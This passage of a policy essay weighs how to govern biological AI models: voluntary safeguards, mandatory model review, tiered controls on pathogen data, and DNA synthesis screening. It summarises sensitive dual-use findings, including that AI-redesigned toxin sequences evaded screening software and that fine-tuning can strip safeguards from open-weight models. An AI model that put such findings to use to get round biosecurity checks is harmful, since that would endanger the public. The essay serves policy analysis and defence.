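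The signatories promised to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and to run them before releasing a model. They also agreed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Developers were supposed to limit access to any system that posed a meaningful, unresolved risk. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, the standards also oblige signatories to report concerning research practices.

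These are sensible promises, but a scientist's signature does not bind their employer, let alone a competitor. GeekWire noted that researchers at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold, were not among the early signatories, although Google had commitments of its own. *Over 150 Scientists Commit to Ensure AI Safety in Synthetic Biology Research*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the pledge but found few concrete actions in it.

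The best evidence on what developers actually do comes from Epoch AI's database, which covers models released since September 2024, several months after the pledge. The figures for general-purpose and biological models are very different:

| Group | Share with any documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| Leading general-purpose models | 95% |
| All other models | 1.4% |

A safeguard here could mean leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data, filtering the model's answers or restricting who can use it. The 1.4% is about 17 models. Only 3% of all models had a documented risk assessment or a risk-related evaluation before release, and most of those were leading chatbot models. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported an earlier count by the same group, which found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. The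 two samples differ too much to show a trend, but neither suggests that precautions had become normal.

These numbers have limitations. Nearly half of the models in the newer database design proteins or small molecules, and many of them probably need no safeguard. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the information from research papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the software reported, which removes false claims but does not catch safeguards the software missed. The true share of models with safeguards may therefore be somewhat higher. The database also does not match models to signatories, so it cannot show whether the people who signed the pledge kept it.

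The more serious difficulty is that Bloomfield and colleagues want to review only a few models, and the average is weak evidence about those. Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable biological models, such as AlphaFold 3 and the protein model ESM3, tended to have more safeguards. Evo 2's developers assessed its risks and kept some dangerous sequences out of its training data. A sceptic could say that voluntary practice is working for the models that matter most.

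I don't think the evidence supports that much confidence.

The second test in the *Science* proposal targets small models trained on sensitive data, which may be too obscure to attract the attention that AlphaFold does. Epoch AI withholds the details of safeguards from its public database for security reasons, so outsiders cannot easily check how models that predict pathogens' traits compare with the rest. If a developer has published a model's weights, others may be able to undo a safeguard by fine-tuning, as scientists did with the first Evo. The counts show that voluntary checks are rare among biological models in general, but not how rare they are among the models that reviewers would want to see.

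### From a compute figure to a regulator's list

The researchers who made the proposal have changed their emphasis since 2024. In November of that year, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) urged governments to decide more quickly which risks deserved most attention and what testing would be adequate. Its co-authors included Cicero and Thomas Inglesby, who had both worked on the *Science* article.

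When Pannu testified to the House subcommittee in December 2025, she no longer used the figure of 10^26. She asked Congress to let CAISI define the narrow subset of biological models that pose risks to society, using a list of capabilities of concern that it would revise at least every six months. CAISI would also develop ways to evaluate biological models, both before release and before development begins, which is earlier than the *Science* article had proposed.

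She wanted the results of these evaluations to have consequences. For example, if a model could reliably design working viruses of many kinds, the rules might forbid its developer to disclose the code or weights. But she did not spell out a general duty to submit models or a power to block their release, and a bill would need both to make review mandatory. She pointed out that even the largest AI companies report their safety results to CAISI voluntarily, and that CAISI had worked with them on testing chatbots while biological models had "not received the same treatment".

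Letting CAISI define the class would allow faster updates, since an expert body can respond to a new kind of model in months, whereas Congress might take years. But a list of capabilities brings back the problem that thresholds are meant to solve, so CAISI would have to translate the list into features that a developer can check in advance, such as the model's purpose, its training data or the compute used. The two tests from 2024 could still serve as a first draft.

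### What the leading AI companies support

Two of the largest AI companies now say they want binding rules. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would require developers to test their most capable models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons. Each developer would also need at least one independent evaluator to read its unredacted risk report and publish a review of it.

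Anthropic agrees with Bloomfield and colleagues that there should be some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. It offers several options without choosing among them. One would let an agency stop a developer from deploying further models if an evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Another would require the agency to go to court first. But the evaluations would not have to happen before each release, and private evaluators would probably carry out most of them at first.

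The framework also covers a different group of developers, those that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Evo 2 falls below the compute threshold, and hardly any university laboratory could meet the financial test. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, but it proposes no test based on biological data.

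In the same month, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes making CAISI the government's main institution for the safety of the most advanced AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the evaluator could not block a release. The power to do so distinguishes mandatory review from compulsory testing.

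In September OpenAI used stronger language. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities. He wanted them to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to "researchers operating nowhere near the frontier", and he warned against turning safety rules into a policy on open weights. The *Science* proposal conflicts with both conditions because its second test could apply to a small academic group with an unusual dataset, and its remedies include keeping weights private.

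Six days later, OpenAI endorsed three bills on biological data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* reports the company's view that they would help to prevent AI from accelerating biological threats. None of them appears to require anyone to submit a model for review:

- The Web of Biological Data Act would create a single point of access to biological data at a national laboratory. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $340 million over the first three years and describes regular outside checks on cybersecurity.
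- The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would have NIST set standards so that scientists could use federally funded biological data to train AI models.
- The SCALE Biology Act would set up a NIST programme on measurement standards for biological data and guidance on developing biotechnology safely, according to Portfolio's *Új fronton lépett az OpenAI* (2026).

Richard Johnson, who leads OpenAI's work on reducing national security risks, said in Portfolio that the company cares about data standards because they would make it possible to keep measuring how models' capabilities and biological risks change. Pannu had also urged Congress to advance the Web of Biological Data, which she expected to include tiers of access control.

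OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act's proposed requirement that leading companies bring in independent evaluators. As introduced, the bill would apply this requirement only to its largest tier of developers. Companies of that size already test their chatbots for biological risks. But most developers of biological models do not report testing theirs, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed that the law require them to.

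## The case for restricting access to the most dangerous data

Some of the researchers who proposed mandatory review in 2024 now want governments to step in at an earlier stage, by controlling who can obtain the most sensitive data on viruses while leaving other data open. Bloomfield, Pannu and others published a second article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, in February 2026. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by Bloomfield and colleagues, describes the plan more fully.

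Pannu explained the change of approach in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. She thought security controls on academic biologists' models looked "pretty intractable" because the biologists publish them so freely. Data is a better point of control because measuring how a virus's genes affect its behaviour takes a laboratory, money and expertise.

The general idea has support beyond the people who proposed it. In February 2025, scientists held a summit to mark fifty years since the Asilomar conference, where geneticists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes the summit's statements, including a condemnation of biological weapons. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, more than 100 researchers there endorsed the principle of controlling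 data to keep AI from helping weapons developers. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed their tiers as a way to carry out that principle. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the group had endorsed "a framework", which makes it sound as if they had approved the detailed plan rather than just the principle.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The plan sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name echoes the biosafety levels that determine how laboratories contain live microbes, but the two scales don't correspond, so data from a high-containment laboratory could belong in a low BDL.

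| Level | Data | Reason for its place | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Little expected contribution to a dangerous ability | None, though providers may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | A model could learn the general patterns of these viruses | Managed access, with activity logs and limits on bulk downloads |
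| BDL-2 | Data on the traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | A model could learn what lets a virus infect new species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity, plus physical security keys |
| BDL-3 | Data on the traits of viruses from families likely to infect people | A model could learn what makes a virus spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each intended use |
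| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms | A model could learn how to make such a virus worse | Pre-screening and the strictest monitoring |

The kind of data changes most between BDL-1 and BDL-2. BDL-1 data describes what a virus is made of, while the higher tiers mostly contain functional data, which records what a virus does and how changes to its genes affect that. The authors suspect that models learn most from functional data. They don't define "pre-screening", which presumably means vetting people before they can apply to use the data.

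Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that 99% was "a pretty good guess" for the share of data in BDL-0, and that BDL-3 and BDL-4 might affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer. Nobody keeps a full count of these datasets, and she said private laboratories were especially hard to see into. BDL-1 would affect far more people than the top tiers, because it would apply to researchers such as a botanist sequencing a tomato virus.

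For the two highest tiers, Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to work inside trusted research environments. These are secure computer systems that hold the data and run researchers' code on it, so researchers never take a copy away. The operator checks each result before releasing it. OpenSAFELY, a British system set up in 2020, lets researchers study the health records of most of the population this way.

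Publishing a model trained on restricted data would defeat the purpose of the restriction. Under the proposal, developers therefore could not export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, and the operator of the controlled data environment could require safety evaluations before any model leaves it. The operator would in effect run a small system of model review. This would be expensive, since existing environments of this kind have not had to support large AI training runs.

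### Why the tiers follow capabilities, and why they cover only new data

Governments have usually controlled dangerous biology with lists of pathogens. Judd (2026) points out in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that one example, the US Federal Select Agent Program, governs physical possession of the listed agents but not access to their genetic sequences. Many of those sequences are in GenBank, a public database.

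Congress could extend such a list to data, and scientists would find it easy to apply. However, it would treat a map of where a listed virus has appeared the same as data from an experiment on what makes the virus spread. It would also miss data on unlisted viruses, even if a model could apply what it learned from that data to a more dangerous relative. The BDLs avoid both problems because they classify data by what a model could learn from it.

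A drawback of this approach is that someone has to predict what a model will learn, a challenge that Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research policy as too vague because it asks scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet they define every tier above BDL-0 by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They intend the wording as a starting point, and they want an expert board to turn it into objective rules that specify viral families, traits and quantities of data. Those rules would still include a list, but it would combine families of virus with kinds of measurement.

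All the tiers above BDL-0 concern viruses, so data on the bacterium that causes anthrax would stay open, even though people have used anthrax as a weapon. Pannu's comments to The Cognitive Revolution suggest this is because anthrax does not spread from person to person and can be treated with antibiotics, whereas a new pandemic virus could do far more damage. The BDLs are therefore meant to prevent pandemics and would do little about other biological weapons.

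The plan also leaves existing data alone. Nobody can recall a dataset once it is on the open web, as Axios notes, so the plan would restrict new datasets before developers can download them. This spares officials a hopeless search for old copies, but the plan's value then depends on future data being much more informative than what is already public. That is plausible for the top tiers, because laboratories are rapidly getting better at collecting detailed data on pathogens. It is less plausible for BDL-1, because a model can already learn the general patterns from the viral genomes in public databases.

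### Two datasets

In the first example, a laboratory makes thousands of versions of an enzyme from a soil bacterium and measures how quickly each one breaks down plant waste. Like the most restricted data, these measurements link genetic changes to their effects, but a model trained on them would learn about enzymes, not viruses. The data belongs in BDL-0, and the laboratory can publish all of it.

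In the second, harder example, a vaccine laboratory tests how well antibodies from vaccinated volunteers block many variants of a respiratory virus, to learn whether last year's vaccine still works. The purpose is beneficial, but the results would show which variants evade immunity. Because the virus infects people, the data belongs in BDL-3 or higher.

The data might belong in BDL-4 if the virus comes from a family with pandemic potential and some variants evade immunity better than the known natural forms. But the scientist in charge has to choose a tier before collecting the data, and the experiment is partly meant to find out whether such variants exist. The authors' examples for the two tiers also overlap, since both include laboratory tests of immune evasion. A cautious scientist would choose BDL-4 and hope that a reviewer moves the data to a lower tier. In either tier, the laboratory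 could presumably still announce that the vaccine needed updating, because trusted research environments can release summary findings.

### From grant conditions to a federal law

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the rules and might provide a simple tool for applying them. A scientist would classify a planned dataset, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board or its delegates would examine the most worrying kinds of experiment themselves. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to companies as well as universities.

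Under the proposal, research funders would begin applying the rules if Congress does not act quickly. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) could require institutions to follow an early version as a condition of its grants. The NIH has helped develop research safeguards before. It pioneered protections for human subjects at its own research hospital, and one of its expert panels helped geneticists write the first biosafety guidelines for genetic engineering.

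Grant conditions would be quick to introduce, but they would not bind companies that take no NIH money. The authors also doubt that the NIH could be neutral, since it is the world's largest funder of basic research and would be judging projects it had paid for. They therefore regard an NIH scheme as a stopgap until there is a federal law. In her testimony to Congress, Pannu also suggested that lawmakers could start by having the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy formalise a framework for data controls.

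An American law would have considerable reach at first because most of the high-tier data comes from the United States, according to Rozenshtein and colleagues. They think the plan will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise a restricted experiment could move abroad and its results could return over the internet.

### A definition for a model-review law

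The 2024 proposal for mandatory review would cover some smaller models if developers trained them on especially sensitive data, but it did not define "sensitive". A statute could define sensitive data as data at BDL-3 or above. Developers would know before training whether the rule applied, because the data provider would have told them the data's level and approved the project. Officials could also compare the provider's logs with the models that developers submitted.

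This would make the data test much more usable, although several details would remain vague:

- The Board would specify how much data an experiment must produce to fall into a tier, but a review law would also need to say how much of it a model must train on. A single BDL-4 record among billions of others probably should not count.
- BDL-1 includes protein structures that a computer has predicted. The higher tiers do not specify whether a model's predictions about a virus's behaviour count as restricted data.
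- Existing data would have no official level. If the law relied on official labels, a developer could train on old public measurements of the same kind and avoid review. If it relied on the descriptions of the tiers, developers would have to classify old datasets themselves.

Officials would also need a way to check what data a model was trained on. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where Pannu works, asked the US AI Safety Institute in its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) to develop tools for detecting highly sensitive biological data in training sets. Until such tools exist, officials could trace data that came from a controlled provider but would mostly have to rely on the developer's own account of the rest.

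### The precedent of human genetic data

Biologists already accept limits on access to people's genetic data. The NIH generally requires scientists it funds to protect the privacy of this data, and committees of NIH employees screen requests to use it.

Judd offers the NIH's All of Us programme as a model. It has enrolled more than 750,000 people and has two tiers of access for researchers. Anyone who agrees to the terms online can see aggregate data with identifying details removed. To see data on individuals, a researcher needs a confirmed institutional affiliation, ethics training and a signed agreement. Researchers run sensitive analyses on the programme's own system and cannot download the data. Judd also cites UK Biobank, which holds linked genetic and health data on 500,000 people under a single access system and has supported more than 18,000 scientific papers. These examples are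 good evidence that researchers can still do productive work when access to data is controlled.

Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide, that scientists have complained of arbitrary or unexplained refusals, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They propose deadlines and appeals to avoid the same problems.

The comparison is weaker as evidence that the controls would prevent harm. Privacy rules protect the people in a dataset, who can consent to its use, whereas pathogen controls are meant to protect everyone else. A leak of genetic records is serious for the people it exposes, but a single leaked copy of a pathogen dataset could in principle help anyone who wanted to start an epidemic. Results are also easier to check in medical research, where a researcher usually wants an average across thousands of patients, which reveals little about any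 one of them. An AI developer wants a trained model, which may have the ability that the controls are meant to contain.

### Sharing data during an outbreak

When a new disease appears, scientists need data about it immediately. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic who admires the plan, considers how it would have applied in early 2020. Researchers published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates. Under the plan, much of that work might have fallen into BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

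The *Science* paper anticipated this problem and suggested that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak. The longer paper calls for removing them from data on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The post replies that a panel would have had to decide in January 2020, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread and perhaps before the panel had met.

An exception limited to the new virus might also be too narrow. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that vaccine designers in 2020 knew which viral protein to target because of earlier research on the original SARS virus. Under the BDLs, some research of that kind would be restricted when the next outbreak began, and the exception would not cover it because it concerned a relative of the new virus.

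Pannu also said that designing the vaccine was very fast, and that clinical trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. The objection still stands, because a week lost in design could delay every later stage. But lifting restrictions also carries a permanent risk, since nobody can restrict the data again after the outbreak ends. It would be safer to approve vaccine and diagnostics laboratories in advance, so that they could use restricted data on related viruses from the first day, and to exempt data on a new virus automatically until a panel decided otherwise.

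### Classification creep

Critics may also worry that narrow restrictions will expand. Officials may be blamed for leaving a dangerous dataset open, but restricting a harmless one will probably draw complaints from only a few scientists. Research ethics boards give some grounds for this fear. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves complain that the boards regularly have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of studies far outside their members' expertise.

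Their answer is to keep the definitions clear and narrow, give scientists a right of appeal, and have the Board revisit the tiers regularly. These measures sensibly guard against careless decisions, but they would not stop the Board from deliberately widening the rules, and it might have good reason to. If models learn to predict a virus's behaviour from its genetic sequence alone, controlling functional data will achieve much less. They accept that they would then have to revise the framework. The Board could abandon many of the controls or tighten those on sequences, which many more scientists use. Congress could limit this risk by requiring new legislation before the Board moved any large class of data up a tier.

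Scientists also have career reasons to resist. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post by the same academic, discusses a related plan to control access to biological AI tools. The author sits on committees that decide promotions and says it took years to persuade them to value open-source software. Most committees would not give the same credit for a tool with managed access, and they could easily treat restricted datasets the same way.

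### A published list as a guide

A malicious reader would learn what to look for from a public list of the most dangerous kinds of data. Scientists have not agreed on how to handle this sort of problem. Diggans, a speaker at a National Academies workshop, called for more formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard, meaning knowledge that could enable harm.

Bloomfield and colleagues do not address this objection directly, but they say their capabilities of concern resemble those that scientists and policymakers have singled out over decades of debate about risky research. Experts already know that it is dangerous to know what makes a virus spread, so they would learn nothing new from seeing this on a list. The list also matters less if access to the data it describes is controlled.

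However, the list would also describe older datasets of the same kinds, and those datasets would remain public. The Board's final rules would also reveal more than the current outline, because they would specify viral families and quantities of data. The Board could keep the most specific parts confidential, but then scientists could not classify their own work, and the rules are meant to leave little room for local judgement. The broad categories seem safe to publish, but the detailed rules would need their own security review.

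### The drive to pool biological data

While these researchers propose restrictions, the US government is trying to make biological data easier to use. In late 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, which Axios says aims to speed up research by building AI systems trained on massive scientific datasets.

Congress is considering a similar effort for biology, the Web of Biological Data Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2026. The Act would have the Secretary of Energy set up a single point of access to biological data. A national laboratory would start a pilot within one year and complete the system within five, according to *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). The commission argues that China collects public data from around the world while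 closing off its own. NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* compares the value of biological data for specialised AI tools to that of internet text for chatbots.

The commission emphasises privacy protection and cybersecurity, especially against the Chinese government. These safeguards would do little to stop an approved American researcher from training a model on sensitive virus data and then publishing the weights.

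Judd supports pooling data but warns that a combined system gives thieves a single target, and that records that are harmless separately might together reveal a pathogen's sensitive characteristics. He suggests letting agencies keep their own datasets while researchers search them through a shared interface. Most data would be open to anyone who accepted standard terms, some would require proof of affiliation with a research institution or company, and the riskiest would carry extra conditions. For detailed data on the most tightly regulated pathogens, these would include biosafety credentials and monitoring of use.

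Unlike the BDLs, Judd's scheme covers data the government already holds as well as new data. It would also leave most genetic sequences in the open tier, whereas BDL-1 would put even data on ordinary animal and plant viruses under managed access. The two schemes could still work together. Judd wants NIST to design a standard label for every federal dataset, with an entry for biosecurity risk, and that entry could record the dataset's BDL.

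Pooling data could make controls easier to accept. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers developing vaccines and treatments would benefit from having all the relevant data on one platform, and that security could be part of the same system. But officials would have to assign the tiers before opening the platform, and under the bill's timetable they might have only a year before the pilot began.

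## The case against mandatory review of models

Some opponents of mandatory review would reject any law that made developers submit a model before publishing it. They argue that regulation should apply at a different point, that the danger is unproven, or that such a law would be unconstitutional. Other critics object to delay, expense and favouritism towards large companies, which a carefully written law might avoid.

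### Controlling the making instead of the design

A design for a dangerous protein is only information until someone makes the protein, and making it often starts with an order for synthetic DNA. Many opponents of mandatory model review want regulation to apply at this stage.

In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, a *Science* editorial, Baker and Church (2024) applied this argument to AI. Baker directs the Institute for Protein Design, whose scientists developed RoseTTAFold, and Church is a geneticist at Harvard. They warned that "overly restrictive AI regulations" could hinder work on problems such as new pathogens and brain disease. Instead, they wanted DNA synthesis companies to check every sequence against a list of dangerous ones before making it. Companies would also keep records of everything they made, which investigators could search only in exceptional circumstances and under criteria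 set in advance. The same rules would apply to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

Baker and Church wanted records of DNA orders because they doubted that screening would be enough. Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, and a protein designed from scratch may resemble nothing in nature. If a new disease appeared, investigators could search the records for its DNA and trace the order. They thought this would catch people in time because biology is so complex that nobody was likely to make a dangerous agent on the first attempt. But a failed attempt in a private laboratory might go unnoticed, and officials would then have no reason to search the records until an attempt succeeded.

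By June 2026, mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis had unusually broad support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised the letter, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The list of signatories in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) also includes Baker and senior figures at Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but said the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

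Opponents of model review can fairly cite the letter as evidence that screening is easier to agree on than review. But it is poor evidence that screening makes review unnecessary, because the letter does not discuss review and one signatory, Thomas Inglesby, had worked on the 2024 *Science* proposal.

AI companies also have an obvious reason to prefer screening. Its burden falls mainly on synthesis providers, not model developers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out. But many providers want binding rules too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support and national security concerns in both parties among the main sources of the policy's political momentum.

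The main Senate bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741. Republican Tom Cotton introduced it in January 2026 and Democrat Amy Klobuchar supports it, but Congress has not passed it. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make providers screen orders and customers. It would also give NIST a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, and require the executive branch to assess existing federal powers and start closing the gaps.

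### Whom the November 2026 policy binds

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaced a 2024 framework and came 15 months after the deadline in Trump's executive order. The most detailed account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit that wants Congress to go further.

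Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) or more, using software that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

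A benchtop machine may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

An offender can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy's reach is limited because it binds only buyers with federal funding. A university biologist with a federal grant must buy DNA from a certified supplier, but a privately funded start-up can buy the same DNA from anyone. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all their customers but does not require a supplier that serves only private buyers to screen any of them. NTI notes that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards, and a rule based on grants only partly corrects that.

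In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) cites a news story in *Science* in which biologists welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned that the policy applies only within the United States and covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy back the old machines, but they don't have to.

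NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and apply the rules to every provider, reseller and manufacturer that sells to American or foreign customers. A statute would also be harder for a later president to undo. Even so, customers might turn to suppliers in other countries. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34% and wants the American and Chinese governments to discuss screening in their AI talks. Hopkins is more hopeful that American rules would spread by themselves, since foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

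### What screening can miss

Bloomfield and colleagues support mandatory screening but warned in a 2024 article that it could miss new constructs. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in 2025. The team used AI tools to redesign toxins and other proteins of concern, then submitted the sequences to the screening software that synthesis companies use. The software failed to flag thousands of the redesigned versions.

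Before publishing, the researchers told the software's developers about the weakness and helped them fix it. After the update, about 3% of potentially dangerous sequences still escaped detection, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Chan and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but its size can't be calculated from a count before the fix and a percentage after it.

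Supporters of review can argue that this result shows AI design tools could defeat the safeguard that opponents want to rely on. Opponents can reply that the industry fixed most of the problem within months without restricting any model. The team also did not show that the redesigned proteins would work. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that the redesign could preserve the proteins' structure "and potentially their function". The tests involved single proteins, and making a toxin is much easier than making a virus that spreads.

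Later evidence is fairly reassuring about current tools. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four updated screening programs on shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the minimum length that the November policy covers, and newer versions of the other two improved on their first results. The programs' scores at that length still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0 is no better than chance. Some of the errors were false alarms, which take up a company's time and annoy honest customers.

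The same article describes a laboratory study that used harmless proteins as stand-ins. Its results suggest that the design tools tested may not yet be able to change a protein enough for the updated software to miss it while keeping the protein working. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that current screening is effective against widely used design tools, but they expect it to become less effective as those tools improve. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Kevin Esvelt of MIT and other developers of a free screening system say they think screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it.

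One answer is better screening. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known sequences. The first versions would focus on toxins, whose functions are easier to predict than the more complicated ones of pathogens. According to Wittmann and colleagues, early work has begun, but no such system is ready for use. They add that short pieces of DNA may not contain enough information for any software to judge, in which case companies would also have to consider the customer and other orders.

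This weakens the claim that screening can replace any attention to models, because screening companies need to know what new design tools can do. If a developer were about to publish a much better tool, the companies would want to test it first and update their software. Requiring developers to notify them before publication would make this possible. Such a requirement is far weaker than a power to forbid publication, and opponents of mandatory review could accept it without giving up their main position.

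### Is the danger too speculative to justify a licence?

The burden of proof usually lies with whoever wants to restrict research, and opponents say supporters of review have not met it. Opponents can point out that Bloomfield and colleagues themselves expressed doubts in 2024, and that Chan and colleagues found no working human pathogen designed by AI.

Developers of protein-design software made a careful version of this argument to the US AI Safety Institute in December 2024, in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). They wrote on behalf of people associated with Rosetta Commons, a consortium that Baker founded and that now includes more than 100 laboratories. They reasoned that developing a new biological agent would require both harmful intent and considerable resources, and that few people have both. They also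 said officials should ask why such a person would use an AI model when conventional methods exist. They wanted any restrictions to be "proportional to demonstrated risks".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about AI, make a broader argument. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes policies that try to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands from policies that make society more resilient whoever has them. They favour resilience because controlling the spread of AI is difficult and concentrates the technology in a few companies. Kapoor signed the open letter on DNA screening. Screening fits this approach because it helps whether a design came from an AI model, a textbook or a hostile government. Gronvall, who considers screening only one tool among many, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which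 would also help in a natural pandemic.

Supporters of mandatory review can reply that demanding a demonstrated risk is unreasonable when the harm might be a pandemic and nobody can recall published weights. The demand is also somewhat circular, because if developers rarely look for dangerous abilities, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, the lack of evidence for them is less reassuring than it seems.

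That reply is a good argument for testing but a weaker one for a licence, since Congress could pay CAISI to test the most worrying models, with their developers' consent or after release, and wait for the results before giving anyone the power to block publication. The risk of waiting is that a dangerous open-weight model might be released in the meantime. How much that matters depends on how quickly the models are improving and how much more a skilled person could do with them than without them.

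### The reasons of the Trump administration and the trade associations

The Trump administration's main argument is about economic and strategic competition. Trump's January 2025 order replacing Biden's policy described existing rules as barriers to American innovation. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris the following month that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent.

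The administration addressed biological risk in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended mandatory DNA screening for institutions with federal research funding and evaluations of advanced AI systems for national security risks. The screening recommendation became the November 2026 policy. But the plan also encouraged developers to release open-weight models, partly because the administration wanted the world to build on American ones. Together with the voluntary testing in the June 2026 order, this amounts to a fairly consistent position that the government should control who can obtain dangerous materials and should learn what the leading models can do, but that developers should not need permission to release them.

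Opposition to mandatory review is easier to defend for chatbots, whose leading developers already let CAISI test them, than for biological models, where voluntary testing has done much less. The argument about competing with China is also weaker when the developer is a university laboratory that publishes its work where Chinese scientists can download it.

Technology trade associations put more emphasis on barriers to new companies and on conflicting state rules. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, attacked Biden's 2023 order as red tape that would keep new companies out of the market. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which also represents several of the largest technology companies, wants one national rulebook for AI. A mandatory federal review would add red tape, but it could help replace fifty sets of state rules if Congress stopped the states from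 adding their own.

### Free speech

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the American government to stop a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A scientist who needed an agency's approval to put a model online could argue that the requirement was a prior restraint on research.

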